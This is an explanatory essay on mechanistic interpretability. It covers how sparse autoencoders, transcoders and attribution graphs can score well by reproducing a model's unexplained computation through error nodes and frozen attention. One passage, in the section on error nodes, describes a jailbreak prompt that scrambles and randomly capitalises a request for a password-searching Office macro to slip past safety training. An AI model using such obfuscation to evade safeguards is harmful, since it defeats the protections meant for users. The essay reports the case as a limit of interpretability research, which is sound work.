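# Interpretability methods that score well by copying the model's unexplained computation

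## What counts as copying a model instead of explaining it?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to describe the computation inside a trained neural network in terms a person can follow. An automatic training process sets the billions of numbers in a large language model, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. The researchers' explanation is often a second, more readable network that replaces some part of the first. They usually judge an explanation by its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the original network's internal values or outputs.

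An explanation with low fidelity describes a different network from the one being studied. However, an explanation can easily achieve high fidelity by copying pieces of the original network that nobody understands and relying on them for the match. A part of an explanation is opaque if it improves the match and has no description a human could understand.

The extreme case of copying a network is a complete trace of every operation it performs on an input, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call a "straightforward explanation" in *Evaluating Explanations*. If the network $f$ turns input $x$ into output $y$, the trace amounts to a formal proof that $f(x)=y$. They assess the trace against a list of virtues from the philosophy of science and find it causal, accurate, precise and open to refutation. But it is not simple, because it compresses nothing, and it treats every input separately, so it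 predicts nothing new. Its details also matter very little, since a small change to a single weight typically leaves the network's performance unchanged. They conclude that the trace is a valid but bad explanation.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had made a similar point in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), about the software that courts, banks and hospitals use to score people. Rudin wrote that a completely faithful explanation "would equal the original model", so the original would be unnecessary and would have been interpretable all along. That last step assumes that people can understand the explanation. Nobody can read the trace of a language model, even though it equals the model, so complete fidelity alone does not show that anyone understands the model.

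### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes weights over the tokens so far, called its attention pattern, and combines information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The MLP then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrix multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

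Both components add their results to a running vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer, for one token, as

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x_{\text{pre}} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}_h(x_{\text{pre}};\ \text{tokens so far}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}).$$

The running vector is called the residual stream. Since every component only adds to it, the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers call any such internal value or vector an activation.

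Labeling individual neurons mostly doesn't work, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) and many other papers suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any further concepts must overlap with the ones already there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that the overlap does limited damage as long as few concepts are present at once. This condition also gives researchers some hope of separating the concepts.

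### Sparse substitutes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, take as their baseline, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}},$$

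where $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes when it is active. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises activity in the latents, and the constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Gao and colleagues' own version, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest latents on each token. They trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In *Gemma Scope 2*, a public collection of such dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) distinguish a "latent" from a "feature", which is the concept in the model that a latent may or may not have captured. The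 distinction matters when someone treats the size of a dictionary as a count of concepts.

A transcoder has almost the same shape and a different target. It takes in the input of an MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output, so Dunefsky and colleagues train it on

$$\|\text{MLP}(x)-\text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

A transcoder can stand in for the MLP. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, thinks the field underrated how large a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models what an activation contains, and if its latents are readable and add up to the activation, they are at least a valid description of its contents. A transcoder models a computation, and it can predict the right outputs while computing them differently from the MLP.

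The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) extends the idea over the whole depth of the model. Its latents take their input from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In Ameisen and colleagues' notation, the latents at layer $\ell$ and the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

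where JumpReLU sets to zero everything below a threshold. The training loss adds up the errors of all layers and charges for active latents:

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big).$$

The tanh function flattens out, so the penalty for a very active latent is barely larger than for a moderately active one. The total penalty is therefore close to a count of the active latents.

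Replacing all of a model's MLPs with the CLT produces a replacement model, in which the attention heads still compute as usual. Ameisen and colleagues built one with 10 million latents for an 18-layer model and tested it on prompts where the original predicted the right next token with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token half the time. They didn't agree more often partly because reconstruction errors compound from layer to layer. To study a single prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model, which adds each layer's error back in and fixes the attention patterns at their original values. Its outputs on that prompt match the original's exactly, but the researchers warn that this does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

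The Jacobian of a layer also bears on that warning. It is the matrix that says how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, $J_{ij} = \partial y_i/\partial x_j$. Two functions can agree at a point and have different Jacobians there. For example, $2x$ and $x+3$ both give 6 at $x=3$, but a small change in $x$ changes the first twice as much as the second. For a layer of ReLU neurons, the Jacobian is a sum over the active neurons of each neuron's output weights times its input weights. Olah argues that it therefore reveals more about the layer's mechanism than a list of outputs does, and is also better behaved than the raw weights, which one can shuffle in many ways without changing the function.

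### What the usual grades depend on

Four measures account for most of the grading. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction misses:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation. (For a transcoder, the MLP's output takes the place of $x$.) The calculation uses only the substitute's total output. It takes no account of which part of the substitute produced that output, or of whether the rest of the model has any use for the share that is missing.

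L0 is the average number of latents active at once on a token. It measures how many pieces a reader would have to look at, but not whether those pieces mean anything, and it leaves out every part of the substitute that is not a latent. People commonly report L0 and FVU together, as a trade-off, but a dictionary can have few active latents and a small error without having found real structure. Gao and colleagues point out in a footnote that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by keeping a separate latent for every possible activation. Its L0 would be 1 and its FVU zero, but it would be a lookup table, which they call "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

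Loss recovered tests behaviour. The researcher puts the reconstruction in place of the true activation, runs the rest of the model, and records the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. The score compares this with the loss after ablation, which here means setting the activation to zero or to its average:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

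This score does reflect whether the missing part matters to the model's predictions, at least on average over the test text. Like FVU, it doesn't show which part of the substitute produced the score. It can also be misleadingly high, because setting the residual stream to zero does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss against a baseline of zero, yet GPT-4 with the autoencoder spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Shi and colleagues add that some papers ablate to zero and others to the average, so their percentages aren't comparable. Dunefsky and colleagues measure fidelity by the plain difference between the two models' losses, which needs no ablation baseline.

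Automated interpretability scores concern the latents alone. A language model writes a description of the text on which a latent is active, and the score records how well that description predicts the latent's activity on other text. The test says nothing about whatever the latents fail to reconstruct, or about whether the model uses what the description names. It may not even say much about training. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries with parts frozen at their random starting values scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. (The unfrozen parts still learned, so the control was not pure noise.)

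Combining these grades causes a problem because FVU and loss recovered depend on the substitute's whole output, while L0 and the interpretability score depend only on its latents. Anything that adds to the output without being a latent therefore improves fidelity without affecting L0 or the interpretability score. A latent that is active on every token does raise L0, but only by 1, which is small compared with the average of 88 for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer CLT.

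### A layer that outputs (10, 4)

Suppose a layer outputs the vector (10, 4) on some input, and a dictionary reconstructs it as (9, 1). The error is (1, 3). Its squared length is 1 + 9 = 10, and the output's is 100 + 16 = 116, so the dictionary has missed 10/116 of the total, or about 9%. (This equals the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, if the average output is zero.) That would be a good score for most published dictionaries.

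In the second coordinate, though, the dictionary produces 1 instead of 4. Suppose a later neuron takes its input only from that coordinate and becomes active when the value exceeds 2. The neuron is active in the original model but inactive with the dictionary in place, so everything that depends on it goes wrong, even though the FVU is still 9%.

Real models show this gap between size and importance. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues that split the vectors representing various concepts into two components. The smaller component, built from directions chosen for their effect on which words the model later produces, held about 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding component of another concept put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, did so in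 5%. The models are proprietary and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

Adding the error back gives (9, 1) + (1, 3) = (10, 4), which matches the layer's output exactly and reactivates the later neuron without changing L0. But this teaches us nothing, because three quarters of what the neuron receives comes from the vector (1, 3), which has no description. The same repair works on any dictionary. If a dictionary outputs (0, 0), the error term is (10, 4) and the sum is again exact. The "explanation" is then just the layer's own output, as in the straightforward explanation, so the perfect score carries no information about the dictionary.

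### Omission, a different mechanism, and copying

Someone who publishes the reconstruction (9, 1) with its 9% error discloses that something is missing. The percentage may understate the damage, as it does here, but readers still know roughly how big the gap is. Ameisen and colleagues likewise report their largest CLTs' reconstruction errors, which are about 11.5% on the 18-layer model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

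A substitute can also produce (10, 4) exactly, using only latents with clear descriptions, and still compute it differently from the original. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, many of which return the same list by different steps. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores and included race in it. Race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only the other two. Rudin objects that the imitation, however accurate, did not show what COMPAS computes. In a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement in internal steps explanatory faithfulness.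 Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness, and test for it by perturbing the original and the substitute in the same way and comparing their responses.

Copying is the repair with (1, 3). The only difference from open omission is that the score no longer shows the gap, which is exactly as large as before. If the researcher displays the error as a separate item and reports how much of the result passes through it, a reader is no worse off than with an openly reported 9%. Copying does harm when someone quotes the exact match and the reader credits it to the latents.

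A substitute can contain a large opaque part copied from the model and still compute its output by the wrong mechanism. The stored error vector (1, 3) is a constant that is correct for one input, so it contributes nothing to the substitute's Jacobian. If the input changes slightly, the true error changes too, but the stored one does not.

In current methods, copying can occur in the error terms that circuit diagrams include as "error nodes", in attention patterns frozen at their original values, and in dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens. It can also occur in the linear skip connection that *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds between a transcoder's input and its output, and in written explanations whose wording encodes information that a reader can't see.

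## What do attribution graphs take unchanged from the model?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model arrived at its next token on one prompt. In Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, the nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the CLT latents active on them, the likely outputs, and error nodes for what the CLT failed to reconstruct. Each edge gives how much one node adds to another. Their introductory example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Latents for words such as "Digital" feed latents that promote the right first letters, and those feed latents that promote "DAG".

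The word "National" has hardly any influence in this graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't cover because it takes the attention patterns unchanged from the original model. It also takes the error vectors from the original model.

### Building the local replacement model

The graph describes the local replacement model, which researchers must rebuild for every prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) explains the construction for ordinary transcoders, and it is the same for a CLT.

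They start by running the original model on the prompt and recording its internal values. These include every MLP output, every attention pattern and every normalization denominator. (Before an attention layer or an MLP processes the residual stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its size. The denominator is the number it divides by.) They then replace each MLP with the transcoder's reconstruction of its output. At every layer $\ell$ and token position $c$, they add back the error

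$$e^{\ell}_c = y^{\ell}_c - \hat{y}^{\ell}_c,$$

where $y$ is the recorded MLP output and $\hat{y}$ the reconstruction. Finally, they freeze the attention patterns and the denominators, which means treating the recorded values as constants.

The result must match the original. Both models start from the same token vectors. Suppose their residual streams agree up to some layer. The attention heads then combine the same vectors with the same weights, so their outputs agree. The transcoder gets the same input as before and produces the same $\hat{y}$, and adding the error gives $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$. The streams therefore agree after this layer too, and so on up to the final output.

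This argument holds however good or bad $\hat{y}$ is. As in the (10, 4) example, the exact match is no evidence that the latents explain anything, and at most shows that the code has no bugs.

*Cross-Layer TopK*, a November 2026 paper on training CLTs, still adds an error node at every layer and token position. It then grades its graphs by the replacement score, the share of influence from prompt to output that avoids the error nodes. Unlike the exact match, this score can be low. But a perfect score doesn't prove that a graph explains the computation either. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the model's own neurons, and the full, unaltered MLPs score 1.0.

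### Why researchers freeze attention and normalization

The error vectors alone would be enough for an exact match. Researchers freeze the other quantities for a different reason, which is to make the influence of one latent on another linear. Attention patterns and denominators depend on the residual stream in a nonlinear way, so with both of them free to vary, there would be no single correct way to divide a latent's input among its causes. Once they are constants, the input to a latent $t$, before its threshold, is a plain sum:

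$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}, \qquad A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier latent $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight connecting the two. (A token or an error node contributes its whole vector, so $a_s$ is 1.) For two CLT latents, the weight is

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}.$$

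The first factor is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and the last is the direction that $t$ responds to. The matrix $J$, a Jacobian computed with the frozen quantities held constant, maps what $s$ writes to the layer and token of $t$. It sums over every route through the residual stream and the attention heads, and each head along a route multiplies the signal by its recorded attention weight.

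The edges are therefore exact only given the frozen values, as Hanna and Ameisen point out. If a latent affects the output by changing where an attention head attends, the graph has no edge for that effect.

Freezing the denominators also leaves out how a change to one number in a vector rescales the others, though researchers have paid this less attention. For example, the vector (5, 12) has length 13, so if the model divides by length, the second number becomes 12/13, or about 0.92. If an earlier latent raises the first number to 9, the length becomes 15 and the second number falls to 12/15, or 0.80, although nothing acted on it directly. With a frozen denominator it would stay at 0.92. Models may rely on this effect. Ameisen and colleagues cite a conjecture by Heimersheim and Turner that layers write new information at ever larger sizes, so that the growing denominator shrinks old information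 and the model doesn't have to delete it. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that frozen denominators are why their local replacement model often gets the size of a perturbation's effect badly wrong, even where it gets the direction roughly right.

### Tracing stops at an error node

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the local replacement model stores the error as a constant. In the original model, the error at layer 10 depends on everything before layer 10, but that dependence runs through the original MLP, whose computation nobody has described.

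The prompt's tokens have no incoming edges because the computation starts there. Error nodes have none either, so they look like a second kind of input. Someone tracing an output backwards may reach an error node in the middle of the network and have no way to find out which words in the prompt produced it.

How much this matters varies from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms despite the error nodes in most of the cases they present, but they also describe one where the method failed. The prompt asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, with the letters of the request scrambled and randomly capitalized to get it past the model's safety training. The model refused anyway. The researchers could see refusal-related latents just before the answer, but they couldn't trace what had triggered them because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words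 were error nodes.

They don't find this surprising, since the text is very unlike the text they trained the CLT on. The failure is still awkward, because strange inputs that might get around a model's training are among those safety researchers most want explained.

### What frozen attention hides

An attention head's QK circuit multiplies a query vector for the current token with a key vector for each token so far, and the products determine the attention pattern, which is how much the head attends to each token. Its OV circuit then copies information from the attended tokens, transformed by a fixed matrix. An attribution graph follows information through the OV circuit but freezes the attention patterns, so it doesn't explain the QK circuit.

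Sometimes the interesting computation is all in the QK circuit. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model picked that word rather than another in the text. Researchers had known the general answer for years. "Induction heads" attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Older methods could uncover this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their own method might count as a regression here.

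A second failure involves a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt and to a latent active on the tokens after it, but it skips the step in which the model determines that 1945 is correct. The researchers manually found three latents that the graph did not show and that are active on correct answers. Interventions showed that these latents play a crucial role.

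The researchers say they found many cases where frozen attention makes the graphs "essentially useless", and that they chose their published case studies partly to avoid the problem. Their experiments for checking the graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so those experiments don't expose the problem.

### Later work on attention patterns

Four months later, much the same team published a partial repair. The method of Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, relies on the fact that an attention score, before the head converts its scores into weights, is a product of two residual-stream vectors with a fixed matrix between them:

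$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k.$$

An SAE writes each vector as a sum of latents, a constant and an error, $x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$. Multiplying out the query-side and key-side sums in the attention score gives one term for every pair of parts, such as $a_i a_j\, v_i^{\top} W_{QK} v_j$ for latent $i$ on the query side and latent $j$ on the key side. The largest terms show which combination of latents made the head attend to the key-side token. A second calculation finds how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so researchers know which heads to examine.

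On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this recovered most of the missing explanation. Some heads on the first "Sally" attend to the title before the name and mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. On the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" latents in the key-side input of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

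The heads that mattered on the multiple-choice question tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice. The researchers could change the model's answer by weakening the "correct answer" latents on option B and adding them to another option. They then tried to trace how the model computes those latents. The graph suggested that the model combines latents for 1945 with latents for the end of the war, but error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens, so the tracing ended there.

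The method also produced a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the color to "banana" if the two fit, and another set does so if they clash. The model doesn't seem to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with "yellow". Injecting "red" and suppressing "yellow" on the query side was enough to flip the answer from yes to no.

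The number of possible routes through attention heads between two transcoder latents grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them, so Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each route then passes through only one head, but the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied. They had tried two alternatives that substitute for the attention layers or their outputs, but both accumulated so much reconstruction error that error nodes dominated the graphs. Their method also explains attention scores but not attention patterns, which depend on how the scores of all the tokens in the text compare.

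An explanation of one attention pattern may not generalize, either. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined how heads in the same model behave across ordinary text. One early head does at least three unrelated things, including linking the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. On individual examples, the pairs of latents suggested a rule that would cover all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They also revisited the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found that none of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. Their best guess is that it finds whatever content the model has marked as relevant, but they are not fully convinced.

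Luger and colleagues say that nobody knows how to do for an attention layer what a transcoder does for an MLP. One attempt is Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces an attention layer with many sparsely active units. Each unit writes in a single direction, but the part that determines where to attend, the QK circuit, has been hard to simplify. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply when this part had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. The final design keeps the full number of dimensions, and the units in each group share one QK circuit. Apart from the sparsity, each group is "almost identical" to an original head. The paper does present evidence that the units are not simply copying the original QK circuits.

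Other groups have worked on the problem outside this framework. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable components without a dictionary of latents. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2, a small older model from OpenAI, to attend to fewer tokens. After this training, 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads accounted for 90% of the attention behind an edge than in the ordinary GPT-2. The resulting graph is easier to follow, but it describes the retrained model, not the original.

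### Sparse feature circuits

Error nodes are older than attribution graphs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used them in diagrams of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and tested what happens without them. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream of every layer. The SAEs' errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance.

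The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like", where the next word should be "does" and not "do". The researchers estimated how much the model's preference would change if a given latent or error took the value it has in a sentence with the opposite grammatical number. The nodes with the largest effects made up the circuit $C$. They then set all other nodes to their average values and measured

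$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the preference for the right verb, $M$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with every node averaged. A circuit that does as well as the full model scores 1.

Sparse circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. But Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favors the sparse circuits, because a neuron is a single number and an error node is a whole vector. So they repeated the measurement without error nodes. Removing the residual stream's error nodes "severely disrupts the model" and limits how faithful any circuit can get. Removing those of the MLPs and attention layers did much less harm. *RelP* (2025) found the same pattern with a different method of selecting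 nodes.

The difference probably comes from where the errors occur. An MLP's error is what the SAE misses in one layer's contribution. The residual stream carries the contributions of all layers so far and is the only source of information for later layers, so an error there can include what many earlier components computed.

The model needs both the latents and the errors for this task. Marks and colleagues also did the reverse experiment, removing a few of the circuit's nodes and leaving everything else in place. The model could no longer do the task, even when all the error nodes remained. They also noticed that less of the effect ran through error nodes in circuits built with better SAEs.

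### Error nodes in Gemma 2 2B

To find out what the error nodes were doing, a later group of researchers rebuilt the circuit for the same kind of sentence in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, using publicly available SAEs. Their results are preliminary, as they say, but few people have looked at error nodes in this much detail.

They again found that removing residual-stream errors did far more damage than removing the others. They also found that the faithfulness measure can be misleading, because it is a ratio whose denominator is close to zero when the full model gives the two verbs nearly equal probability. If the full model scores 0.5, the averaged model 0.4 and the circuit 1.0, faithfulness is 0.6/0.1 = 6. Scores like this distort the mean, so the researchers kept only the prompts on which the model was confident, about a third of some 50,000. For a circuit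 of roughly 1,000 nodes, mean faithfulness fell from 0.833 to 0.526. The individual scores formed two clusters, with the circuit working well on about half the prompts and failing almost completely on the rest. The researchers did not claim that the original Pythia results have the same flaw, partly because they had selected their own nodes by a different approximation.

In the circuit diagram, the important error nodes formed a chain. They sat on the last token of the prompt, connected mostly to one another from layer to layer, and led to a latent for "plural subject" at layer 18. This suggested that a model may build up a concept over several layers, and that an SAE trained on a single layer might not capture the unfinished versions. If so, the error nodes would hold intermediate steps in computing later latents.

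To test this, the researchers replaced the last token's residual-stream errors with their averages in all but the final two layers, and faithfulness fell to 0.13. They then restored selected latents to their original values while leaving the errors averaged. If the errors matter only because they help to compute those latents, faithfulness should recover.

Restoring the "plural subject" latent alone wasn't enough, but restoring the 25 or so most important latents in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to about 0.75 to 0.85. A large part of the errors' effect on this task therefore passes through latents that the SAEs capture a few layers later. In another experiment, averaging the errors only in layers 11 to 18 reduced faithfulness to about 0.3, which also suggests that the effect comes from errors in the layers just before those latents.

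The result fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it. The errors might instead contain ordinary, finished concepts that the SAEs never learned, and restoring later latents would bypass those equally well. The restored latents also repaired the damage more completely when the errors were set to zero than when they were set to their averages, which is hard to explain under any hypothesis because zeroing should disturb the model more.

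A commenter on the study raised a more basic objection. A model's later layers have only ever processed complete activations, so an MLP might fail on a reconstruction without its error simply because that kind of input is unfamiliar. The error would then matter because it keeps activations in their normal range, even if it contained no information about the sentence.

One of the researchers replied that the errors do seem to carry such information. If you take a sentence with a singular subject and replace its error with the error from the plural version, the model shifts toward the plural verb. A vector that only kept activations in range wouldn't have this effect. The commenter agreed that this made the objection much weaker, but noted that both explanations could be partly true. That seems right to me, given the evidence so far.

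### The case for keeping error nodes

Leaving out error nodes is usually worse, because reconstruction errors would compound again and the graph would describe a model that behaves differently from the one under study. Marks and colleagues defend their error nodes as a principled way to separate what the SAEs have captured from what they haven't yet.

The graph shows error nodes explicitly, and a latent's input is a plain sum, so a reader can check how much of that input comes from error nodes. If a latent receives 3.5 from tokens and other latents and 1.5 from error nodes, 30% of its input is unexplained. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the influence of error nodes as one of the statistics it gives to a classifier that looks for mistakes in a model's reasoning. Frozen attention has no corresponding node, so the graph doesn't show how much of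 the answer depended on where the heads attended.

Incomplete graphs have also led to hypotheses that held up in experiments. This matters more than the exact match does. Shi and colleagues, who rank claims about latents by strength, hold that the strongest ones require an intervention and a measured change in behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph showed one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so the last digit changed and the tens digit survived. (Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact digits.)

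With attention frozen, a direct edge between two latents is a fixed linear effect, so intervening on the first is almost certain to confirm the predicted change in the second. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and say the real test is whether the effects further along the path also appear.

Hanna and Ameisen ran a test of this kind on Qwen-3, Alibaba's family of open models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they traced continues with "an", and its graph contains latents for "accountant" that are active before the article. Setting such planning latents to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". On prompts where models had failed, multiplying the latents by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random latents didn't help. The effect was much weaker when they held all other latents fixed, so it runs partly through intermediate latents,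 as the graph had indicated. The interventions had almost no effect on prompts where the correct article was "a", which is more common. Even for "an", the planning latents carried only a modest share of the graph's total influence, and Hanna and Ameisen think much of the rest passes through latents that promote an article without favoring either one.

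## What is in the part that sparse autoencoders fail to reconstruct?

Error nodes would matter less if the errors vanished as dictionaries got larger. Gao and colleagues initially expected this to happen, since a wide enough SAE can reconstruct any activation, if only by acting as a lookup table. But when they trained SAEs of increasing width, the errors followed a curve of the form

$$L(n) = a\,n^{-b} + e,$$

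where $n$ is the number of latents. The first term shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows, and the constant $e$ remains. Leaving out $e$ made the fit substantially worse.

For the GPT-4 SAEs, they also fitted a formula that includes $k$, the number of latents active on each token. With its constants rounded, it amounts to

$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017\,+\,0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}.$$

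The second term is the floor, about 20% of the variance for $k=32$ and 18% for $k=128$. By the same formula, an SAE with 16 million latents and $k=32$ fails to reconstruct about 30% of the variance. Only 10 percentage points of that are above the floor, and doubling the number of latents would remove about one percentage point.

If the floor is real, wider SAEs of this kind will never capture roughly a fifth of what these activations contain, and researchers will need another way to describe it. But the floor is extrapolated from a fitted curve, and a very slow decline can look the same. Gao and colleagues suspect that activations contain components with different amounts of structure, perhaps including pure noise. When they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors, the error fell with an exponent of -0.04, compared with about -0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, halving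 the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 small and 33 million times as many for noise.

### Predicting the error from the activation

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error directly. "Dark matter" is a common name for whatever an SAE fails to capture. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

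The size of the error was very predictable. A weighted sum of the activation's entries explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, with weaker results in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the size of the activation or the number of active latents, did much worse.

They then tried to predict the whole error vector by multiplying the activation by a matrix $B$:

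$$x - \hat{x} \approx Bx.$$

This explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. The share was lower for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents.

The (10, 4) example shows why a matrix might be able to do this. Suppose a dictionary has no direction for the second coordinate. It reconstructs (10, 4) as (10, 0) and (3, 7) as (3, 0), so the errors are (0, 4) and (0, 7). A matrix that deletes the first coordinate and keeps the second predicts both errors exactly. We would therefore expect predictable error if the SAE has not learned some of the directions the model uses.

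$B$ must be doing more than correcting for SAE reconstructions being systematically too small, by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs. If that were all it did, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, but Engels and colleagues measured about 0.5.

### Linear and nonlinear error

What remains after both the SAE and the matrix have made their contributions is the nonlinear error. Its share of the variance is

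$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\ \hat{x} + Bx\big),$$

where $R^2$ is the fraction of variance in the activation that the sum explains. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, this number hardly changed with the width of the SAE, as long as L0 stayed the same. It fell when L0 rose.

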